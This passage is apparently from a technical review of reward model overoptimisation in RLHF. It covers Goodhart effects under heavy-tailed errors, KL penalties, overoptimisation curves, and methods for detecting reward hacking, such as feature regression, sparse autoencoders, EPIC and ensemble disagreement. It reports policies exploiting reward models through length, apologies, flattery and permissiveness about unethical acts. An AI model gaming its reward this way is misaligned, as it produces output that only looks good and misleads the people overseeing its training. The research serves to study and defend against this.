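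In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches cases where the relation between measure and goal differs from that in the familiar data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to favour longer answers, although beyond some length extra words no longer make an answer better. Halving the scores would not help, because the familiar data do not cover such long answers and so contain no evidence of the change.

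The heavy-tailed example has features of both. The error is pure noise and its distribution never changes, yet the highest scores are worse evidence of quality than moderately high ones. Someone who knew the distributions of quality and error could handle this by choosing answers that score about 3, but developers rarely know how common the largest errors are.

### What a KL penalty guarantees

Kwa and colleagues ask whether the usual KL penalty in RLHF, with weight β, protects against errors. It does in the normal example, where the best policy under the penalty has an expected score of 2/β and an expected value of 1/β, at a divergence of 1/β². Reducing β from 1 to 0.5 therefore raises the expected value from 1 to 2.

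Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected value grows without limit as β approaches zero. They also prove that a light-tailed reward can rise only by a limited amount for a given divergence, and hardly at all when the divergence is close to zero.

A heavy-tailed reward has no such limit. In the heavy-tailed example, suppose a policy gives 1% probability in total to answers that score above 1,000 and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Those answers score about 1,500 on average, so the expected score rises by 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.17. With normal error, the same divergence could raise the expected score by at most 0.8. A policy that instead gives 0.001% probability to answers scoring above a million also gains 15 points, at a divergence of 0.0003. Neither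 policy noticeably improves the expected value, because those high scores are almost entirely error.

For any heavy-tailed reward, the same construction can reach any expected reward at any divergence above zero. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, because the policy earns an arbitrarily high reward but is no more useful than the policy it started from. They extend the proof to language models, where each step adds one token and the reward depends only on the finished text.

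Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, which might still increase value. They also point out that a model with a limited text length has finitely many possible outputs, so its reward cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. How well the theory works as an approximation in practice depends on how common very high scores are.

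One remedy is to cap the reward, although this can distort a true reward that is itself heavy-tailed, such as a trader's profits. Another is to change the penalty. The χ² divergence used by Laidlaw and colleagues is about 470,000 for the first policy above and 470 million for the second, even though the second has the lower KL divergence.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested penalties based on Rényi divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence and the logarithm of 1 + χ². They made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their magnitudes to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Under the other Rényi penalties, it typically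 rose and levelled off.

The comparison favours the alternatives somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 throughout and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. Some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty. Raising scores to a power also preserves their order, so it would not affect best-of-n selection, which uses only the ranking.

### How heavy the tails are in practice

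Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a statistic that settles at a stable value if the tail follows a power law.

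The scores Pythia gave to random tokens and the scores Starling gave to Llama's texts both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Llama's texts are the more relevant test because RLHF doesn't start from a policy that writes random tokens.

Sampling rarely finds the highest scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences with an algorithm designed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the base policy, Llama. Llama was so unlikely to write this sequence that a policy using it in 1% of answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, while its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. A policy could gain far more reward at the same divergence by favouring ordinary high-scoring texts.

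These results suggest that the error is light-tailed too, since a heavy-tailed error would normally make the scores heavy-tailed. But a sample of 16,000 texts would probably miss a very rare style, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to create heavy tails for their experiments.

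### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues had already found in 2022 that more optimisation does not always help, so the errors cannot always be light-tailed and independent. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers according to which one the gold model scored higher, and used 90% of the pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised policies against these proxies and recorded the gold model's scores.

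The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves that fitted best were

gain from best-of-n selection = d(α − βd),

gain from reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the weight of the KL penalty. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. In the second, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

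Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold scores of policies optimised against them fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

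They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because normal, independent errors would have kept the gold score rising. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that value and error depend on each other, so the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse, although they cannot rule out heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models.

When optimisation leaves a policy worse than it began, that is evidence that the scoring error depends on an answer's true value. If the error were independent of value, a better answer would have at least as good a chance as a worse one of scoring above any threshold, so the answers above the threshold would be at least as good on average as the full set, whatever the tails of the distributions. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n selection and to the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Independent errors can stop selection from improving the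 result, but they cannot make it worse on average than a random choice. In the chatbot experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, unpenalised training left the policy worse than it began, which suggests that the overrated answers were worse than average.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept producing such answers until training collapsed.

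### What later work confirms and revises

Other researchers have found the same rise and fall in different settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements instead of gold scores. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the decline. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rises and then falls as the number of answers in best-of-n selection increases, unless the selection penalises uncertainty.

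The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on unfamiliar questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps. By step 600 it had fallen, while the proxy score had climbed to 72%.

It is less clear whether the fall is inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it inevitable for a broad class of methods, including best-of-n selection. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the same analysis allows four outcomes with an imperfect proxy, depending on the conditions: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

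Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one in which the largest possible gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but one based on M itself explained only 57.1%. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √log M over all the alternatives.

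The formula implies that developers should let K grow roughly in line with log M, so 500 times as much data justifies only about 6.2 more units of divergence. The theory behind it treats the values of different answers as independent, which means that comparing two answers provides no information about any others. Real reward models do generalise to new answers, and Aouad and colleagues tested theirs on new prompts, so the close fit is better evidence for the formula than for the independence assumption.

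Collecting new comparisons during training is another way to delay the decline. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model at k evenly spaced stages would add βd log k to the gain from reinforcement learning, if α and β stay the same at every stage. Going from one stage to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

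### When score and value stay together

An imperfect proxy is safe to maximise if its errors are small everywhere. Suppose every score is within ε of the answer's true value. The best answer then scores at least its value minus ε, and the highest-scoring answer scores at least as much. That answer's value is at most ε below its score, so it is at most 2ε below the best value.

In a discussion of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a commenter used this argument to claim that Goodhart's law concerns failures of generalisation, not approximation. The claim is right about errors with a known limit, but the limit must hold for every answer the policy could give, and a test on familiar answers cannot show that it does.

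In the paper's geometric account, training first moves a policy in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a limit on what is achievable, it has to change direction, and the true reward may start to fall. A smaller angle makes a fall less likely. But the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, so it can be large even when the two rewards agree on everything a policy normally does.

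If errors have no limit, the relationship between score and value at the highest scores depends on the tails of their distributions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies independent values and errors that both follow power laws. If value has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and value among the top scorers approaches 1, because an exceptional score then usually comes from an exceptional answer. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative before approaching zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that when value has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, even an overall correlation of 0.99 may not justify selecting fewer than the top 14%.

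Dependence between value and error is not always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider values and errors that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. At high scores, the expected value is approximately

score × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance between score and value, so in this case a proxy positively correlated with value remains useful at any score.

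This guarantee depends on the joint normal distribution, and light tails are not sufficient. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, value is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of value. Answers with values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other answers have no error. Very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors, so the expected value of the top scorers approaches 1 (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0) instead of growing indefinitely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the worst answers have the heaviest-tailed errors. The error again averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, but the expected value of the top scorers falls without limit.

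Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that very capable systems would lead to bad outcomes almost regardless of the details. They assume that most possible outcomes are nearly worthless compared with the present state of the world. In the heavy-tailed example, strong selection returned the policy to the average of its own earlier answers, which is harmless. A system that can bring about almost any outcome could instead end up with one typical of everything it could achieve, which would be a catastrophe under this assumption.

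They prove that, under their conditions, avoiding this with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount produces good outcomes. The argument depends on how rare good outcomes are among those the system can reach, and the experiments on language models do not measure that rarity.

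## How to detect that a learned objective will fail on new cases

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence of accuracy on answers unlike those in the data, so developers need other checks. Developers who have only a reward model can edit an answer and see how the score changes. Other checks require labels for many texts, access to the network's internals, saved copies of the policy, a trusted reward for comparison, or enough computing power to train another policy. Some checks run during policy training and flag suspicious answers as they appear.

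### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual test compares the scores of two answers that differ in a single feature. If padding an answer with empty sentences raises its score, the reward model rewards length or something else that padding adds. Because testers make the change themselves, correlations in the training data cannot mislead them. They can also try combinations missing from the data, such as an answer that is both short and excellent. The same test works on a DPO policy's implicit reward.

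The testers must first guess which feature to change. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for candidates using saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that affect the output most. They studied one reward function learned from a small grid world, where an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The map showed that the function's output depended almost entirely on the image after each move. The agent covers the block upon reaching it, so that image alone does not show where the block was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the function returned 1 whenever no goal block was visible.

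They checked the guess with images that never occur in the game. With no block anywhere, the function returned about 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With a block in each corner, it returned about 0 when the agent reached one of them. With many blocks, it returned a large negative number.

Yet this function trained a good policy, even in a version of the game with two blocks. Reaching one block hid it, which raised the score from slightly below zero to about zero, and this was enough incentive. A counterfactual test can therefore show that a score is wrong without showing that the error affects behaviour. Michaud and colleagues still expect the function to fail if the game contains an object that removes all the goal blocks, because the agent would then go to that object.

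Saliency maps also showed that a reward learned for the video game Seaquest relied on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, where the display changes one step too late to be useful, the learned reward relied on the ball's position instead.

Edits that change only one feature are harder to make in text. For example, shortening an answer may also remove its final full stop, and that may affect a reward model's score too.

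### Regressing scores on named features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, examined many features at once. They took 160,800 pairs of dialogues that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless models, and had GPT-4 Turbo label every text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended features. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were not. They then fitted

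score = constant for the pair + Σ β_feature × (1 if the text has the feature, otherwise 0) + error.

Each coefficient β estimates how many points a feature adds to the score when the other listed features stay the same. The harmlessness coefficient was −0.85 in a reward model not trained on these comparisons and 2.09 in one trained on them. The eloquence coefficient fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the trained model still scored eloquent texts higher.

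Collinearity affects these coefficients just as it affects learned weights. Revel and colleagues drop features whose variance inflation factor is above 5. This steadies the remaining coefficients but changes their meaning. Suppose a reward model gives length a weight of 1 and quality a weight of 0, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. Their variance inflation factor is 5.3, so the rule removes one. If it removes length, the regression gives quality a coefficient of 0.9, and the reward model appears to reward quality.

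Auditors can write short excellent answers and long poor ones until length and quality are no longer correlated, then score them with the reward model. This was too expensive when developers collected the original comparisons because they had to pay people to judge the texts, but a reward model can score any number of them cheaply.

Revel and colleagues also found that in 26% of pairs, the trained reward model gave the higher score to the text that annotators had rejected. Doubtful labels explain part of this disagreement. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where it disagreed with them both times. Rewriting texts in a more positive tone made the reward model more likely to disagree with the annotators.

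### Searching the reward model's internal features

A regression covers only the features that someone thought to list. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looks for others inside the network. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time, drawn from a large set, in the hope that each feature will have a recognisable meaning. The study applied autoencoders to six layers of a seven-billion-parameter reward model, with about 32,000 features per layer. It used a fast approximation to pick the 300 features with the largest estimated effects on the score, then removed them one at a time and recorded how the score changed.

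Features for web addresses and for "I don't know" lowered the score, while features for thanking the assistant and for telling users they were right raised it. Editing answers confirmed these effects. For example, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Removing the features narrowed the score gaps between original and edited answers but usually did not close them. Even removing the five most important web-address features together left part of the gap unexplained.

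One commenter found a likely source of the low scores for web addresses. In the training data, "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199. Penalizing web addresses therefore ranks 83% of these pairs correctly, but it would do harm if the policy had to cite sources. Another commenter asked whether developers could find the same features by reading high-scoring answers and editing them. The author replied that autoencoders help isolate each effect, but the study did not compare the two approaches.

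### Inferring objectives from a training run

Developers can also study how a policy's answers changed during training. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) does this with a method called Obj-Disco, which uses saved checkpoints to build a short list of weighted objectives in plain language, such as "increase response length and verbosity".

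In each round, the method selects prompts on which the current list of objectives predicts the reward badly. A language model reads successive checkpoints' answers to these prompts and proposes objectives that might explain the changes. The method picks the proposal that most reduces the prediction error, but adds it to the list only if other language models can score answers consistently from its description and the scores follow a predictable trend over training.

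Chen and colleagues test a finished list by training a new policy on it and dividing the new policy's score under the original reward by the original policy's score. The ratio was consistently above 90%, so the list works as a training signal. It may still be incomplete, because leaving out an objective that rarely matters would hardly change the average score.

Obj-Disco was also applied to a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In 58.8% of 34 runs, its list of objectives included an undesirable one, such as being more permissive when discussing illegal or unethical acts. A simpler method, prompting a language model for all the objectives at once, never found an undesirable objective, and a fixed list of 15 objectives written in advance identified one in 44.1% of runs. If runs are independent, three runs of Obj-Disco have a 93% chance of finding such an objective at least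 once. In a smaller comparison, using all the checkpoints revealed the problem in three of four runs, while using only the first and last revealed it in one of four.

The method relies on language models as judges, and it can describe only changes that have already happened. The checkpoints' answers will not show a failure that occurs only on prompts outside the dataset.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

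If developers have a trusted reward, they can compare the learned reward with it directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why watching a trained policy is not enough. Suppose a user ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent optimising either reward goes to A, so its behaviour looks correct. But if A becomes unreachable, an agent optimising the learned reward goes to C, which the user ranks last.

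Their measure is EPIC, which Tien and colleagues used in their robot experiments. It first removes potential shaping, which changes rewards without changing the best behaviour. The adjusted reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average is over states S and S′ and actions A from distributions that the user chooses. If shaping has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the first term in the brackets cancels γΦ(s′), the second cancels −Φ(s), and the third cancels the constants that remain. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions and converts it into

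distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Tien and colleagues measured 0.707 for their larger network, so its reward was uncorrelated with the true reward on the cases the policy reached.

Gleave and colleagues prove that following the best policy for the learned reward, instead of the best policy for the true reward R, loses at most

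16K‖R‖ × distance/(1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K measures coverage. Under either reward's best policy, no transition may be more than K times as likely as in the chosen distribution. The loss cannot exceed twice the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, so the bound is informative only for distances below 1/(8K). This requires a correlation above 0.97 when K = 1, and within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 when K = 1,000.

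The adjustment step combines states at random, including pairs between which no move is possible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where they are inaccurate. Gleave and colleagues include impossible moves on purpose, because they may be possible in a new environment.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define worst-case regret over all pairs of policies, not just the best ones, and show that EPIC then gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. Their own measures give both. One of them replaces the reward for taking action a in state s by the average of

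R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)

over the next states S′ that can actually follow, where V is the long-run reward under some fixed policy. Unlike EPIC, this also ignores reward that moves between the possible results of an action. The two adjusted rewards are then rescaled and compared. The method requires the environment's transition probabilities, so it suits a policy that will stay in a known environment, whereas EPIC was designed for environments that may change.

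Chatbot developers have no true reward to compare a learned reward model with. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by their distances from each other, on the assumption that a larger group is more likely to be right. But reward models that have learned the same shortcut would also form a group.

### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

In many experiments, researchers train a reward model and a policy together. The policy acts, annotators compare samples of its behaviour, and the reward model trains on the new comparisons. The policy's success then shows only that the reward model gave suitable guidance at each stage of training. To test whether the finished reward model can train a policy from scratch, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues freeze it, train a new, randomly initialised policy on it, and measure how much true reward this policy earns (*On The Fragility of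 Learned Reward Functions*, 2023).

McKinney and colleagues did this with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using comparisons generated from the true reward. They trained the first policy for different numbers of steps, up to eight million, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training made the first policy better but the new policies worse. With eight million steps, most of the comparisons were between good runs, so they suspect the reward model learned little about the clumsy behaviour a new policy starts with.

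The errors were visible in a simpler environment with two rooms joined by a small doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first policies rarely left that room, so the comparisons included little behaviour from the outer room, where the learned rewards had some spuriously high values. Some new policies did much better than the first ones, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first.

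Retraining is expensive, and it reveals only the errors that the new policy reaches. It probably reveals less for language models, because a new policy would usually start from the same pretrained model and might learn the same behaviour. Starting from another model or weakening the KL penalty would make the test harder. If the new policy does badly, developers still have to rule out a failure of reinforcement learning, as Tien and colleagues did by comparing the learned reward's scores for good and bad policies.

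### Disagreement between reward models

During training, a policy writes too many answers for people to check, so developers need an automatic warning. They can score each answer with an ensemble of reward models and use the standard deviation of the scores as the warning. They can also lower the reward for answers with a high standard deviation, an approach called pessimism.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common forms of this penalty from a single formula. They treat an answer's reward r as uncertain and imagine an adversary who can make low values more probable, at a cost of β times the KL divergence from the original distribution. The adversary minimises the sum of the average reward and this cost, which gives

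effective reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β)).

The result approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches 0. If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). Developers were already using the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance as separate rules.

If eight of ten reward models score an answer at 3 and the other two score it at −1, the average score is 2.2.

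| β | Effective reward | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −12.02 |

With β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a value far below any of the ten scores, because the scores are not normally distributed.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary as for the policy's KL penalty, but only for simplicity. They also show that a Bayesian derivation without an adversary reverses the signs, so that uncertainty raises the effective reward. Pessimism is therefore a deliberate precaution and doesn't follow from uncertainty alone. It also needs a good estimate of the uncertainty, but with five reward models the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%, even for normally distributed scores.

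Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can be a poor predictor of their error. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on labels drawn from those predictions, so they could calculate the ensemble's error on every pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. Larger ensembles and larger models improved it only modestly. When they used disagreement to choose which comparisons to label, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

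Gleave and Irving suspect that reward models fine-tuned from the same language model are too similar, which fits Eisenstein and colleagues' results with different pretraining seeds. The average predictions of Gleave and Irving's ensemble were still well calibrated. When the ensemble gave a summary an 80% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 80% of the time. These probabilities reflect how divided people are about a pair of summaries, but they do not show where the reward model lacks data.

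### Distance from familiar answers

Developers can also measure how unusual an answer is. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how familiar answers vary:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where s is the list of the answer's features, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the familiar answers' features. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.999 between quality and length, the points (3, 3) and (3, −3) are equally far from the average in a straight line. Their Mahalanobis distances, however, are 3 and 134.

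When the reward is a weighted sum fitted by least squares, this distance determines how uncertain a score is. With n answers and noise of standard deviation σ, the learned score has a standard deviation of σD/√n. In the example with 100 answers, this is 13.4 points at (3, −3), which is also how much one of the learned rewards overrated the short excellent answer.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply the distance inside a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each answer into a short list of numbers. Its training objective keeps information that predicts the annotators' choices and penalises other information. They estimate μ and Σ from answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning, and then train the policy on

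reward − λ × D(s),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the compressed answers are normally distributed, the squared distance, D², follows a chi-squared distribution, so Miao and colleagues can calculate a threshold that only 1% of familiar answers would exceed. In their experiments, the share of answers beyond the threshold stayed low early in training and later rose sharply, so developers could use that rise as a signal to stop training.

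Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify answers that exploited the reward, based on signs such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. Across four language models, these answers were consistently much further from the familiar ones than normal answers. They also compared policies based on Llama2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows how often the policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty won or lost, and the remaining cases were ties.

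| Alternative training method | Helpfulness prompts: won / lost | Harmlessness prompts: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM with a KL penalty | 57% / 13% | 30% / 24% |
| Lowest score in an ensemble | 46% / 17% | 51% / 15% |
| Average minus a multiple of the variance | 50% / 16% | 57% / 11% |

Because GPT-4 both identified the exploiting answers and judged the policies, the experiments could miss faults that GPT-4 fails to detect. The alarm also depends on the compression, since outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to exploiting answers. Compression does not remove every spurious feature either. If length helps to predict the annotators' choices, the training objective keeps information about length.

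### Error in predicting the reward model's hidden state

*From Curiosity to Caution* detects unusual answers with a second network, which learns to predict the reward model's hidden state, meaning its activations at an intermediate layer. This predictor trains only on ordinary answers, so it should make larger errors on unusual ones. Each answer then receives the score

reward − λ × ‖predicted state − actual state‖².

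Researchers had previously used such prediction errors as a bonus, to make agents explore unfamiliar situations. Here the error is a penalty.

The experiments used this score for best-of-n selection with up to 512 answers from a three-billion-parameter language model. The predictor was trained only on answers to school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Reward model alone, best result for any n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | Reward minus penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
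|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two less familiar tests, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error. The penalty can therefore improve results by favouring typical answers, without identifying the reward model's mistakes. In one example, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000, probably because the answer did not follow the required format.

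The main method, which trains a predictor on the reward model's hidden state, reached 81.0% accuracy on school mathematics with 512 answers. In the same test, accuracy never exceeded 74.9% when the predictor learned the outputs of a random network instead. The most accurate predictors gave slightly worse results than simpler ones, apparently because they also predicted the hidden states of unusual answers well.

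Both penalties fit Hahami and colleagues' formula if they are used in place of the variance. For instance, subtracting λ times the squared prediction error is correct if the reward is normally distributed with a variance of 2βλ times that squared error. The experiments did not test whether the variance behaves this way, so developers still have to find a suitable λ by trial.

### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

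Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report evidence in *Pessimism's Paradox* that staying close to the reward model's training data does not necessarily make a policy safe. They used DPO to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model, setting β to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. Higher values of β keep the policy closer to its reference policy. They then trained each version further on the average score of three reward models.

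The most conservative version's answers were closest to the reward model's training data, with an average cosine distance of about 0.163, against 0.175 for the least conservative. Yet the reward models disagreed more about the most conservative version, with an average standard deviation of 2.09 against 1.80. Sahoo and colleagues also measured how far the reward models' scores outpaced accuracy on mathematics problems during the further training. This measure rose from 31 for the least conservative version to 146 for the most conservative.

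The evidence is weak because it comes from three values of β and one family of models, and three results fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. The strength of the penalty in the second stage also depended on β, so the versions differed in more than their starting points. The three policies had almost identical entropy, a measure of variety, although Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes answers less varied. Cosine distance from the average training answer also does not account for how the data vary, so it can miss unusual combinations of features that a Mahalanobis distance would detect. Even so, the results suggest that distance and disagreement can give opposite signals.

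The example of quality and length shows why neither distance nor ensemble disagreement measures error. A lasso fit that keeps only quality scores the short, excellent answer at 2.7, close to its true reward of 3. But the answer's Mahalanobis distance is still 134, so a distance penalty would discourage a good answer that the fit had scored almost correctly. Ridge regression scores the same answer at about 0.03. Refitting it on new samples of 100 answers would change this score by only about 0.13, so an ensemble of such fits would agree closely on a score that is about three points too low.

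The other checks have blind spots too.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits, guided by saliency maps | Features that change the score when they should not | Features that nobody tests; whether the error changes behaviour |
| Regression on named features | Which listed features go with high scores | Unlisted features; the separate effects of correlated features |
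| Sparse autoencoders | Unexpected features inside the reward model | Effects that the extracted features do not capture |
| Objectives inferred from checkpoints | Unintended trends during training | Rare behaviour; failures on prompts outside the dataset |
| EPIC and related distances | Differences from a trusted reward | Errors on cases that are rare in the chosen distribution |
| A new policy trained on the frozen reward | Errors that the first policy never encountered | Errors that the new policy does not encounter either |
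| Ensemble disagreement | Answers whose scores the data leave undecided | Errors that all the reward models share |
| Mahalanobis distance | Unusual answers, including unusual combinations of features | Errors on familiar answers |
| Error in predicting the hidden state | Answers unlike those the predictor trained on | Errors on familiar answers; unusual answers that are easy to predict |

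## What this means for specifying objectives

When developers write an objective themselves instead of learning it from data, its terms still have to apply to situations the developers never considered. A written objective does avoid sampling noise and weights fitted to accidental correlations.

### When a label no longer fits

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the second CoinRun experiment, argues that writing the objective by hand does not solve the problem. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, set out the argument, with Armstrong among the authors. It has three premises:

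1. Labels such as "happiness" and "death" name clusters of features that usually occur together, not fundamental properties.
2. New situations separate these features.
3. An objective stated in those labels then has no settled meaning, because different features give different verdicts.

Before the twentieth century, for example, a stopped heart was a good definition of death because it occurred together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. With modern surgery, these features no longer always occur together. A patient's heart can stop during an operation, and the patient may be walking the next day. A police system that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Doctors now generally define death by brain function, but a technique for repairing brains would force them to change the definition again.

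Franklin and colleagues call this kind of breakdown model splintering. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. On the AXRP episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says an old concept may have one clear successor or several. For example, energy has a clear successor in relativity, while temperature has at least two successors, a physical quantity and the feeling of heat.

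Written rules for language models also leave cases open. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values from a list of 3,307. It links strong disagreement between models on these scenarios to problems in OpenAI's model specification, a public document on how its models should behave. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that such tests reveal contradictions and ambiguities even among models trained on the same specification. Because most of these scenarios set two values against each other, they don't show that clusters of features are the usual reason written rules leave cases open.

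### Cows on grass and camels on sand

If a label is ambiguous, a system can look for several meanings that fit the data and then find out which one people intended. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this for classifiers. In its running example, the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could label every image correctly using either the animal or the background. Ordinary training finds only one of these solutions, usually the one that uses the simpler feature.

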